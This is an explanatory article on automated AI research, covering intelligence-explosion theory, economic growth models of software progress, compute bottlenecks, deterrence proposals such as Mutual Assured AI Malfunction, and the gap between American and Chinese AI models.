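# Automated AI research and international stability, with the case for deterrence and coordination

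## Background: AI research, strategic stability and deterrence

Automated AI research means AI systems doing some or all of the work of AI research and development, including proposing ideas, writing code, running experiments and analysing the results. The companies that build the most advanced systems, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, already use their own models for much of this work. It became a question of international security because AI systems that can design better AI systems might make progress speed itself up, a possibility mathematicians raised in the 1950s and 1960s. A state whose companies built such systems first could pull far ahead of its rivals or lose control of the systems, and a rival that foresaw either outcome might attack the work before it was complete. Since 2025 the debate over remedies has focused mainly on deterrence, in which states threaten to sabotage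 each other's most dangerous AI projects, and on an agreement to slow or halt the work.

The debate takes half its vocabulary from machine learning and half from nuclear strategy.

### How AI research works

A modern AI system is a neural network, a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers called weights. Training sets these weights by running huge amounts of data through the network and adjusting them slightly, over and over, to improve its answers.

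Research on such systems usually begins with an idea, such as a different layout for the network, a better mix of data, or a new way of rewarding good answers. The team turns the idea into code and tests it, often by training one small model with the change and one without it, then comparing them. Small tests can mislead, because a trick that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, treat this as an open question. Researchers may learn little about the largest scales from small experiments, but they have already managed some extrapolations from very small ones. Ideas that pass these tests go into a full training run, which can now take three months or more. The developers then test what the finished model can do and whether it behaves safely, and use the results to come up with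 new ideas. They can also keep improving the model after the main run, without retraining it from scratch, in a stage they call post-training.

AI systems now take part in most steps of AI research, and their role is largest in coding. Anthropic reports that the AI share of its approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. Writing code is only one step, so this figure is a limited measure of how much research is automated overall. By its own count, Anthropic's systems completed 26% of its R&D work with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March. For other steps, the evidence comes from demonstrations. Chan and colleagues cite work in which models, in some situations, predicted better than human experts which research ideas would succeed. They also cite an automated pipeline that produced an idea, ran the experiments and wrote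 a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading conference, though workshops can have laxer standards than the main programme. They note that OpenAI's GPT-6 still fails some debugging tasks that the company's experienced researchers can finish, given hours or days.

All of this consumes compute, the chips and computing time used to train AI models, run them and test research ideas. A company has to divide a limited supply among those three uses. When AI systems do the research, they also need chips to run on, which leaves fewer for their experiments. Compute is also the most physical part of AI research. It sits in large buildings that draw a great deal of power, and a foreign government can count, inspect or bomb those buildings. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) compares AI chips to enriched uranium for this reason, and cites a correlation of over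 95% between the compute behind a model and its score on standard tests. That correlation probably overstates the contribution of compute somewhat, because methods improved over the same years in which compute grew. Chan and colleagues warn that this makes the two contributions hard to separate.

Progress in AI has two sources, hardware and software. Hardware progress means better chips and more of them. Software progress covers everything else that makes a system better on the chips a company already has: data, algorithms, code, and the organisation of research. According to estimates that Chan and colleagues cite, the cost of running a model at a fixed level of ability has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the task, and a substantial fraction of that fall came from software.

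Better hardware usually requires factories and data centres that take years to build, but a company can use a better model in its own research almost as soon as training ends. A feedback loop that runs through software alone could therefore be fast, and it could happen inside one company, where outsiders would see little of it. Most of the debate over automated AI research concerns this software loop.

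### From Turing to "intelligence recursion"

Alan Turing, the British mathematician who helped found computer science, suggested in a Manchester lecture around 1951 that a machine with human abilities "would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers" (*Intelligent machinery, a heretical theory*, 1951).

The idea of an intelligence explosion came from I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better machine than people can, and the better machine could do the same again. Good wrote that there would "unquestionably" follow an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence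 far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. The paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early.

Good's "unquestionably" was too strong, because his argument shows that each machine could design a better successor but leaves open how much better it would be and how long the next step would take. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, progress may slow sharply even if it never stops. The central quantitative dispute, which economists have expressed as an equation, is now whether growth in research labour outpaces this rising difficulty. The loop also doesn't require a machine that excels at everything, as Good's does. A system that was superb at AI research but mediocre at chemistry or diplomacy could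 start it just as well. Chan and colleagues expect AI research to be among the first kinds of work to be automated, since it is mostly digital, has many clear measures of success, and is the work AI companies know best.

Current writers use two terms that are easy to confuse. Chan and colleagues use "intelligence explosion" to describe the pace of progress, meaning an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. "Intelligence recursion" describes how the research is done, and Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang define it as "fully autonomous AI research and development". Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They picture a population of AI systems designing the next generation, whereas older writing tended to imagine a single program rewriting itself. They ask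 the reader to suppose that one AI does world-class research at 100 times human speed and is then copied 10,000 times, which would give the labour of a million researchers. Even if the overall speedup were only tenfold, they write, a decade of AI development would fit into a year.

A recursion and an intelligence explosion can each occur without the other. AI systems might take over all the research and still run short of chips, data or good ideas, so that progress was steady rather than explosive. Progress might also accelerate sharply while people still did part of the work. The distinction has practical use for governments because a state can forbid an activity, or threaten to attack it, and letting AI systems run research without people is an activity. A pace of progress, however, can be seen only in its results, and Chan and colleagues concede that defining an intelligence explosion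 precisely is left to future work.

Some people hope, and others fear, that automated AI research will produce superintelligence, which Hendrycks and colleagues define as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Some writers call this artificial superintelligence (ASI). Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a looser term for AI that can match people across most intellectual work.

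### Strategic stability, deterrence and striking first

Strategic stability is a condition among armed rivals in which none sees an advantage in striking first. Many strategists add that none should see an advantage in rushing to build new weapons. In a crisis, stability fails when a leader believes that waiting means losing the chance to act. Over years, it fails when each side's weapons purchases frighten the other into buying more. The concept developed around nuclear weapons but doesn't depend on them. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for the American research organisation RAND, Mazarr applies it to a period in which the United States or China might think the other is on the verge of superintelligence.

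Deterrence is one way of keeping such a situation stable. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, describe it as shaping others' perception of risk in order to influence their behaviour. Deterrence by punishment threatens to harm the opponent after it acts, for example by destroying its cities if it seizes a province. Deterrence by denial threatens to make the attempt fail, as a well-fortified border does. A punished state loses things it already had, while a state whose attempt merely fails loses what it spent and the prize it hoped for, so it may decide that the gamble is worth a try. Threats of denial are often easier to believe, however, because a government has an obvious interest in defeating an invasion and a much less clear one in burning the invader's cities after losing the war.

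Sabotage of a weapons programme is mainly a form of denial. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear facilities, set the programme back but did Iran little other harm.

A preemptive attack responds to one that the other side seems about to launch, with its forces already moving. A preventive attack targets a threat that is still growing, because the attacker expects to be weaker later and prefers to fight now. International lawyers are divided over preemption and mostly hostile to prevention. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Neither attack took place, so the cases are better evidence that leaders and thinkers consider prevention than that they carry it out.

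Writers on AI use "preemptive" and "preventive" loosely. Hendrycks and Khoja speak of states "preemptively" sabotaging AI projects that they see as imminent threats, but most strategists would call a strike on a data centre in the middle of a training run preventive, because the data centre has not been used to attack anyone. The difference in wording reflects a real disagreement about how close a research programme must come to a decisive result before anyone can fairly call the danger imminent.

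The main model in this debate, for both supporters and critics, is mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear standoff in which each side can devastate the other even after being struck first. Stability requires this ability to retaliate, not just large arsenals. If each side could destroy the other's missiles on the ground, each would have reason to fire at the first alarm, and would know that the other did too. A retaliatory force that can survive an attack, known as a "secure second strike", removes that incentive. This is why nuclear powers hide missiles in submarines, bury them in hardened silos and move them about on trucks. Against such a force, an attacker gains nothing by going first, and a defender who gets an ambiguous warning has time to find out whether it is real.

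By this logic, even a modest missile shield can encourage a first strike. Suppose a state owns 1,000 warheads and a surprise attack would destroy 95% of them. The remaining fifty could still ruin most of the attacker's large cities, so the attacker holds back. If the attacker had a shield that could stop fifty warheads, it would be almost useless against the full thousand but could stop nearly all of those that survived a first strike, which gives the attacker a reason to shoot first. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted much of this reasoning when they signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which limited such shields and left both populations exposed. Anything that helps one side find submarines, track mobile launchers or intercept the last few missiles has the same effect, and Hendrycks and colleagues fear that advanced AI might help with all three.

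Their proposal, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which rivals sabotage any state's bid for AI dominance, takes its name from MAD. Hendrycks and Khoja acknowledge that MAD relies on retaliation after an attack, whereas MAIM relies on disrupting a project before it succeeds and needs no retaliatory force in reserve. In the terms above, MAIM leans towards denial. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, draw a different lesson from the Cold War and seek stability by making the AI industry more resilient.

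### The main papers, 2025–2026

- March 2025: in *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks and colleagues set out a plan for AI rivalry built on deterrence by sabotage, keeping dangerous AI from terrorists, and national competitiveness.
- March to September 2025: critics responded. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, assessed the plan for RAND within days; Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, questioned whether any state would gain a large enough lead; and Jason Ross Arnold, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), argued that rivals would struggle to see each other's progress.
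- 22 September 2025: Hendrycks and Khoja answered the critics in AI Frontiers, a publication that Hendrycks edits and his centre funds.
- November 2025: the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that has long warned of extinction from AI, published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), draft treaty text with commentary, intended to stop anyone from building superintelligence.
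- July 2026: AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, subtitled "Plan A", laid out as a recommendation a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040.
- September 2026: Chan and colleagues, 22 authors who include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, assessed the evidence for an intelligence explosion and proposed policies to prepare for one.

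## How automated research could speed itself up

Whether AI research can speed itself up depends on how much of the work AI systems can do and how much further progress that work leads to. The share of the work they can do has changed quickly during 2026, though most of the figures come from the AI companies themselves. The effect on further progress is harder to know, and estimates of it are based on a few economic models and rather thin data.

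### How much of the work AI systems do

By Anthropic's count, the share of research that its AI systems complete with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. The company notes in a September post on measuring the pace of AI development that its own models did the rating. OpenAI reported the same month in *Research acceleration* that, by its own measurements, it now has an "automated research intern", a system able to do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people still decide what to research. Help Net Security reported that people had to step in on over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents finished successfully.

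*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects more company figures. Anthropic's engineers merged roughly eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. When Anthropic compared Claude's research decisions with those of its human researchers, its Mythos Preview model did better 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the Claude models of 2025. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute going to internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. That figure is also self-reported, and OpenAI did not give the starting share. But chips are scarce, and a company would be unlikely to shift them to AI coding so quickly if it got nothing back.

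The best-known outside measurement comes from METR, a non-profit that tests the most advanced models. Its "time horizon" is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites METR's result for Claude Mythos Preview, "at least" 16 hours, which is about the most METR's present tasks can measure. The horizon doubled roughly every seven months at first and has doubled about every three months since 2024. Chan and colleagues extend the faster trend to projects of several months by mid-2028. Starting from 16 hours in spring 2026, the horizon would reach about six weeks of full-time work by mid-2028 if it doubled every seven months, and about four years if it doubled every three.

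The horizon is also a narrow measure. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that even an infinite horizon would mean only that a system was perfectly reliable on the kinds of computer tasks in METR's set. The system could still be unable to keep learning, or to learn from a few examples.

Agents have done less well in tests on real research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers written for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. These are only two cases, but they fit the common view that AI systems are better at execution than judgment. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, a later model, reports no sustained twofold acceleration.

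The 26% figure makes this sound more surprising than it is. If Claude did 26% of Anthropic's research instantly and everything else took as long as before, the research as a whole would go only 1.35 times as fast (1 divided by 0.74). Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, which says that the parts of a process that are not sped up limit how fast the whole can go. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an example from June 2026, when human review had become the bottleneck at Anthropic because Claude wrote code faster than people could check it. Anthropic concedes that no AI system can yet design and build its own successor unaided, and that such a system is not inevitable.

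### A growth equation for fully automated research

To see what might happen if AI systems did all of the research, Chan and colleagues use an equation from the economics of innovation:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here A is the quality of AI software and dA/dt is the speed at which it improves. E is the amount of research labour, human or artificial. The exponent λ (lambda) sets how much extra labour speeds up progress. At λ = 1, doubling the labour doubles the speed of progress. The exponent β (beta) sets how quickly new ideas become harder to find as the software improves. The equation leaves out any shortage of chips or data.

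As long as people do the research, E grows only as fast as companies can hire. Full automation ties E to A. If better software halves the computing needed to run an AI researcher, the same chips can run twice as many of them, so E equals A multiplied by some constant. Software that makes each AI researcher cleverer, without making it cheaper to run, fits the equation less neatly. It works only if gains in ability count as proportionally more researchers, an assumption that Chan and colleagues call "potentially questionable". Putting E = kA into the equation gives

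dA/dt = c × A^(1+λ−β)

where c is another constant. Dividing both sides by A gives the proportional growth rate, c × A^(λ−β). If λ is larger than β, this rate rises as the software improves, and progress accelerates. Economists usually state the condition through the ratio r = λ/β, the returns to research effort. Above 1, growth in research labour outruns the rising difficulty of finding ideas. At exactly 1 progress continues at a steady rate, and below 1 it gradually slows.

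In their worked example, Chan and colleagues use λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which makes r about 1.39. Each doubling of software quality then multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or 1.31, so the next doubling takes only 76% as long. They set the first doubling at 4.5 months, an estimate of how long software improvements now take to double training efficiency. The second doubling takes 3.4 months, the third 2.6 and the ninth about two weeks. After nine doublings, about 17 months have passed and progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start, so work that used to take a year takes about five weeks.

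Halving λ to 0.70 reverses the result. With r at 0.69, each doubling takes 24% longer than the one before. The software never stops improving, but the ninth doubling takes just over two years.

| Doublings of software quality | Months elapsed, r = 1.39 | Months elapsed, r = 1 | Months elapsed, r = 0.69 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 10.5 | 13.5 | 17 |
| 5 | 14 | 22.5 | 36 |
| 7 | 16 | 31.5 | 66 |
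| 9 | 17 | 40.5 | 111 |

The accelerating case cannot go on forever. If every doubling takes 76% as long as the last, infinitely many doublings would take only 4.5 ÷ (1 − 0.76), or about 19 months. Software quality cannot become infinite, so the equation must fail before then. Chan and colleagues accept this and expect r to fall below 1 as AI nears physical and computational limits, but they don't know how far off those limits are. Their tenfold speed-up comes only about two months before the 19-month point and requires software to become some 500 times better on the same hardware (nine doublings), so it depends heavily on the equation holding over that range.

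The value λ = 1.40 is also odd. Economists normally expect λ to be 1 or less, because researchers working at the same time duplicate one another's efforts. A value of 1.40 would mean that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles progress. Long-run growth rates give a much better estimate of the ratio r than of λ and β separately, so the high λ may not affect the direction of the result, but it does affect the speed. If λ is capped at 1 and r stays the same, the tenfold point moves from about 17 months to about 23.

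In a separate calculation, Chan and colleagues estimate how large the automated workforce might be. They estimate that OpenAI alone has enough compute to generate about 10^13 tokens (words or pieces of words) a day. On a set of AI research tasks, models produced about 5 × 10^5 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. Dividing the first number by the second gives 20 million researcher-days of work every day. Leading companies now employ thousands of researchers. Chan and colleagues say their estimate could be too high or too low by a factor of about ten.

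The estimate assumes that OpenAI devotes all its capacity for running AI systems to research, leaving none for customers, and that those systems match human experts at today's running costs. Twenty million researchers also would not make thousands of times as much progress as a few thousand, because they would repeat one another's work and compete for the same chips. The growth example is cautious in one respect, because it starts from the present pace and leaves out this sudden jump in labour.

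### Estimates of r

The equation's outcome depends on r, and the main estimates of r come from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025), which used the history of computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and language models. Chan and colleagues report that the central estimates lie between 1.2 and 1.9, with 90% intervals of 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21. Only the last interval excludes values below 1. The estimates point towards acceleration after full automation, but slowing progress is well within their range.

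There is little doubt that research has diminishing returns. In farming, drug development and computer hardware, keeping progress steady has taken ever more researchers as the easier discoveries ran out. The argument for treating AI as an exception is that the supply of researchers would grow as the technology improved, which has never been true of farming. So r could be above 1 even though ideas have been getting harder to find, and the dispute is over how much harder they get.

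The data are poorly suited to settling this question. Ho and Whitfill measured research labour by counting the different authors who published in a field. This count misses people in neighbouring fields whose ideas the field borrowed, but a wider count would include people who contributed nothing. If the number of people publishing in the field and the number of these outside contributors grew at different rates, the estimate of r is wrong and could be either too high or too low.

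A more serious problem is that compute and software improved together over the whole period, and some software advances help much only at large scale. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, brings large gains with a lot of training compute and fairly small ones with little. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which capability equals training compute, T, multiplied by the smaller of T and A. Once A exceeds T, better algorithms add nothing until training compute increases. The real effect is probably weaker, but to the extent that it exists, r measured while the supply of chips was growing rapidly will be too high for a loop running on a fixed stock of them.

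Other omissions push the estimates down. Most estimates cover only the main training run, leaving out post-training and the software tools that companies build around a finished model. They also treat research labour as a head count, although many mediocre researchers may be unable to do what one exceptional researcher can. Economists have tested equations of this kind on growth of a few per cent a year, but nobody has checked whether the equations hold when research labour doubles in weeks.

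### Chips for experiments

A software loop multiplies research labour while the number of chips stays the same. Researchers can partly make up for scarce chips by choosing experiments more carefully or running smaller ones. But if every good idea eventually needs a large experiment, extra researchers will end up waiting for chips.

Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), to describe how easily labour can replace compute. When σ is below 1, fixed compute sets a ceiling on research however much labour there is, but when σ is above 1 there is no such ceiling. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) shows that with σ above 1, the condition for explosive growth is the familiar one, r above 1. With σ below 1, an explosion requires ideas to become easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu think this fairly implausible, and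 it would mean that human researchers could have set off an explosion without any help from AI.

They then tried to measure σ from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became far cheaper relative to researchers' wages over those years, and the companies bought much more of it per employee. This gave an estimate of 2.58 for σ, which would make compute and researchers strong substitutes.

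The second version counts experiments near the size of the largest current models instead of raw compute. Because the largest models kept growing, the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages. The estimate of σ drops to −0.10, which economic theory doesn't allow but which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, adding labour without also adding large experiments produces no extra progress.

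A single set of 27 observations, one for each company and year, supports opposite conclusions depending on whether the frontier model sets the size of a useful experiment, and the data can't show which conclusion is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed that every company always spent a third as much on it as on training, a ratio taken from one report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate by the research group Epoch AI for the same company and year that looks very different, with 10% of R&D compute going to final training runs and 90% to experiments. Whitfill and Wu warn that their second estimate could be "badly wrong" if the ratio changed over time.

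Even if compute limits the pace of software progress, the limit may be high. Davidson, in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, works through a formula equivalent to a σ of about 0.83, under which an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would raise the pace about 30-fold at most. A decade of progress at the present rate would then take four months. A σ close to zero would leave almost no room for a speed-up.

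Ho and Whitfill reach a less favourable result with a different argument. If compute accounts for about two-thirds of research effort, a 1% increase in labour raises effort by only a third of 1%. That cuts the returns to labour to roughly a third of their previous value, which puts them below 1. The same cut in the worked example on the previous pages would lower r to 0.46 and lengthen the nine doublings from 17 months to more than 23 years. Of all the frictions, this one seems the most likely to prevent an explosion outright.

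Better evidence would have to come from inside the companies. Ho and Whitfill propose randomly assigning compute budgets to research teams to measure how much they can do with less. *An apple picking model for AI R&D*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues against expecting much from running such tests soon, because today's AI agents cannot carry out the whole research process. The returns to their work will diminish for that reason alone, so a disappointing result would be weak evidence about a later system that could do everything.

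The number of chips will not stay fixed in practice either. The world's AI computing capacity is growing about 3.3-fold a year, and better AI brings in revenue that pays for more of it. This second loop is slower than the software one, but it could still relieve a compute bottleneck within a few years, unless local opposition or a lack of money or electricity prevents it. Cunningham and colleagues note that American developers cancelled at least 20 data centre projects in the first three months of 2026 after local opposition.

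### Data and tasks that resist automation

Until recently, AI companies relied mainly on internet text and demonstrations by human experts to train their models. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that the supply of internet data will grow too slowly to sustain even the current pace of progress after 2028. Newer models avoid this limit in mathematics and coding by making many attempts at a problem and learning from the ones that a computer can confirm as correct. AI research suits this method because an agent can change training code, run it and see whether the model learned faster, whereas in biology it would have to wait for laboratory experiments.

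An acceleration might stay narrow. Cunningham and colleagues model a loop in which AI systems get rapidly better at improving algorithms while their usefulness elsewhere rises slowly. Mathematics and software would advance quickly, while fields with slow or ambiguous feedback would lag. The loop could also broaden, for instance if AI systems discovered a method that lets models learn new subjects from very little data. How much military power a government could gain from a narrow lead is a separate question.

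Some parts of AI research will also be harder to automate than others. Suppose that training a model has two steps, each using half the compute, and AI systems cut the compute needed for the second step by a factor of 100. Total compute falls by only 49.5%, because the first step is unchanged and now accounts for nearly all of what remains. Progress would look very fast for a while and then stall until AI systems learned to improve the first step as well. Other gains have a fixed limit. A program that already uses 50% of a chip's theoretical speed can at most double its performance. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts" of this kind, which could easily be mistaken for the start of an explosion.

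*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates two kinds of improvement that the simple growth equation combines. Capability is the share of AI research tasks that AI systems can perform, and efficiency is the amount of research they get from a unit of compute on those tasks. A loop needs both to keep going, because the remaining human tasks would delay research if only efficiency improved, and the same chips would be spread over more tasks, adding no AI researchers, if only capability improved. When the study varied its uncertain inputs at random, efficiency had lower returns than capability in 80% of cases, which makes it the more likely bottleneck. Anthropic's rise to 26% mostly measures capability, so on this account it is little evidence about efficiency.

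Chan and colleagues point to theoretical work by Davidson, Halperin and others in which automating both software and hardware research quickly enough leads to explosive growth, even though some tasks are hard to automate. This shows that such growth is possible in theory, but nobody yet has data on which research tasks will take longest to automate or how much they would slow the rest.

### How long each cycle takes

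In the worked example, the third doubling of software quality takes less time than a three-month training run, and the ninth takes about two weeks. Most of the improvement would therefore have to come from methods faster than training a new model from scratch.

Ord objects that growth equations of this type assume that every improvement feeds back immediately. He instead models growth as a sequence of steps, where each step is one pass through the feedback loop. A step raises A by some amount and takes some time, which he calls the generation time. If there is a minimum generation time, only a finite number of steps can happen before any given date, so A stays finite however much each step raises it. A can become infinite by a fixed date only if generation times shrink towards zero fast enough for their sum to be finite.

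Ray Solomonoff, an early AI theorist, described such a case in 1985. If computers did the work of doubling their own speed, and each doubling took half as long as the last, a first doubling that took two years would lead to infinite speed after four years in total. Ord thinks it highly unlikely that real generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero.

Letting improvements take effect only when a training run ends removes the impossible date at month 19 but leaves plenty of room for acceleration. With Chan and colleagues' numbers and three-month steps, software quality is about 18 times the starting level at month 18. The 500-fold gain that the smooth equation reaches at month 17 comes between months 27 and 30, with growth still accelerating. That delay of about a year might matter a great deal to a regulator or a rival.

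Companies can also shorten the cycle by improving a finished model through post-training, or by training to the same level with less compute. Ord notes that the loops range from seconds, for an agent rewriting the software tools around it, to decades, for replacing the machines that print chips. But the fastest loops change only a small part of what makes an AI system good, and he expects them to run out of gains soon if everything else stays the same.

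He finds it plausible that growth would start at today's human-driven rate, then accelerate as AI systems take over more of the work and shorten each cycle. Once the cycles can't get any shorter, growth would hold steady at a much faster rate, then level off as the software approaches some limit. Such an explosion could fit many years of progress into a short period even if it ended well short of perfect intelligence.

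### Whether the loop already sustains itself

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI has reached "self-sustaining acceleration", meaning that AI systems alone can speed up progress, with no growth in staff or training compute. An intelligence explosion driven by software would first require such acceleration, but the acceleration might be too small or brief to produce one.

Their test multiplies three quantities and asks whether the product is above 1. The first is the return to research, which is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. They estimate that both have roughly tripled each year, which makes the return about 1. The second is how much a more capable model adds to research effort, for which they have almost no direct evidence. The third is how strongly capability responds to better algorithms. They put it at 6.5, measuring capability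 with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a score that combines many benchmarks. For the product to be above 1, the second quantity would have to exceed 1 divided by 6.5. Each extra ECI point, which is the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8, would therefore have to raise research productivity by at least 15%.

Cunningham and colleagues make a rough comparison with reality using the 16 points of capability between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude had made them about four times as productive by spring 2026, which works out to about 9% per point. Reaching the threshold for a self-sustaining loop would have required a gain of roughly nine times. Technical workers in a METR survey put their own gain at between 1.4 and 2 times, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold estimate is very likely too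 high. They conclude that the loop does not yet sustain itself, though each point of capability now seems to add more to research than it used to. Chan and colleagues read the same work as a sign that newer systems are approaching the threshold.

The gap between the 9% estimate and the 15% threshold is less secure than it looks. The threshold assumes that algorithmic efficiency triples each year, a figure from a 2024 study of the main training run. Cunningham and colleagues also list a 2026 estimate for the whole process of building a model, which puts the gain at tenfold a year. With that figure and everything else unchanged, the return to research becomes about 2.1 and the threshold drops to about 7% a point, below the 9% estimate. However, research effort has probably grown faster than threefold a year since OpenAI and others began giving so much compute to AI coders, which pushes the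 threshold back up. METR's *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026), by two of the same researchers, calls the calibration "very loose" and says that a long and rapid acceleration cannot be ruled out. The best guess still seems to be that the loop fell short in mid-2026, but the finding is too uncertain to extend to 2027.

Forecasts do little to narrow the uncertainty. In August 2025, METR asked forecasters about a threefold acceleration by 2029 in the growth of effective compute, which combines chips and algorithms. AI experts gave it a median chance of 20%, and forecasters with strong track records gave it 8%. Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a 60% chance that an AI system able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. These forecasts conflict less than they seem to, because a system could build its successor without progress getting any faster.

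*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) treats AI self-improvement rather like an epidemic, with a reproduction number that compares the strength of the feedback with the rising difficulty of research. When the number is above 1, each improvement leads to a larger total amount of further improvement in later generations. The number can cross that threshold while overall progress still looks ordinary, just as an epidemic can spread before hospitals notice. A surge of new chips can also make progress rapid while the number is still below 1. A rival government that watched only how fast another country's models improved could therefore mistake either case for the other.

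## How a research lead could become a shift of power

People usually measure a lead in AI research in months, but the capability gap also depends on how fast the leader is progressing. If automated research accelerates, a follower can stay six months behind while the gap between its systems and the leader's keeps growing. To gain power over other states, the leader would still have to turn better software into better weapons and a larger economy, and any of these steps could fail.

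### What six months become

Suppose two states follow the growth equation in Chan and colleagues' worked example, one six months behind the other. While people still do the research, software quality doubles every 4.5 months in both states, so the leader's software is about 2.5 times as good as the follower's. Then the leader automates all of its AI research, and the follower does the same six months later. Thirteen months after the leader's automation, its software is about 6 times as good as the follower's, and after 17 months it is about 35 times as good. The gap in quality grows even though the follower still reaches every level six months after the leader.

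The gap widens only if r, the returns to research effort, is above 1. At exactly 1 it stays the same, and below 1 it slowly closes.

| Months since the leader automated | Leader's advantage, r = 1.39 | Leader's advantage, r = 1 | Leader's advantage, r = 0.69 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5-fold | 2.5-fold | 2.5-fold |
| 13 | 5.9-fold | 2.5-fold | 2.0-fold |
| 17 | 35-fold | 2.5-fold | 1.8-fold |

These figures are illustrative and depend on strong assumptions. They assume that each state automates everything in a single step, that both own the same number of chips and never run short of them, and that neither copies, steals from or attacks the other. If improvements arrive every three months instead of continuously, the gap reaches 6-fold at about month 24 and 35-fold only after month 30. With continuous improvement, the gap is very sensitive to timing near the end, when ten more days widen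 it from 35-fold to about 50-fold.

A 35-fold gap is about five doublings, so the six-month lead has grown to the equivalent of 23 months of progress at today's pace, which is where the example starts. That is a large lead, but about two years also separate the best models of autumn 2024 from those of autumn 2026, and it would be hard to argue that a state with the newer models could impose its will on a nuclear power that had only the older ones. The same lead might matter much more once AI systems can invent weapons.

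Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, make a similar point about what they call a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough superiority to take control over everyone else. People who want their country to race seem to imagine that, at some level of AI, a state could overpower even a rival one level below. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think it at least as plausible that a state would need to be at level 30 while its rival was at level 15. In that case an ordinary lead of a few months would never be enough, and the danger would depend on whether progress accelerated enough to put many levels between the two.

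### The gap between American and Chinese models

Since 2023, every model at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index has come from the United States. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, ranging from four to 14. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation put DeepSeek V4, a Chinese model from spring 2026, about eight months behind. On cyber tasks, Britain's AI Security Institute estimated a gap of four to seven months for leading Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*.

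Other measures show almost no gap. The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) reports that Stanford University's 2026 AI Index put the gap at 2.7%. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* gives a similar figure from Bloomberg Intelligence, based on a benchmark where DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's model 83.4. But a gap in test scores is a poor guide to a lead in time, because scores bunch together as models approach the top of a test, and the last few points may be the hardest to gain. Results also depend on who does the testing. DeepSeek presents V4 as roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, whereas CAISI's tests put it closer to the older GPT-5, as The Decoder reported.

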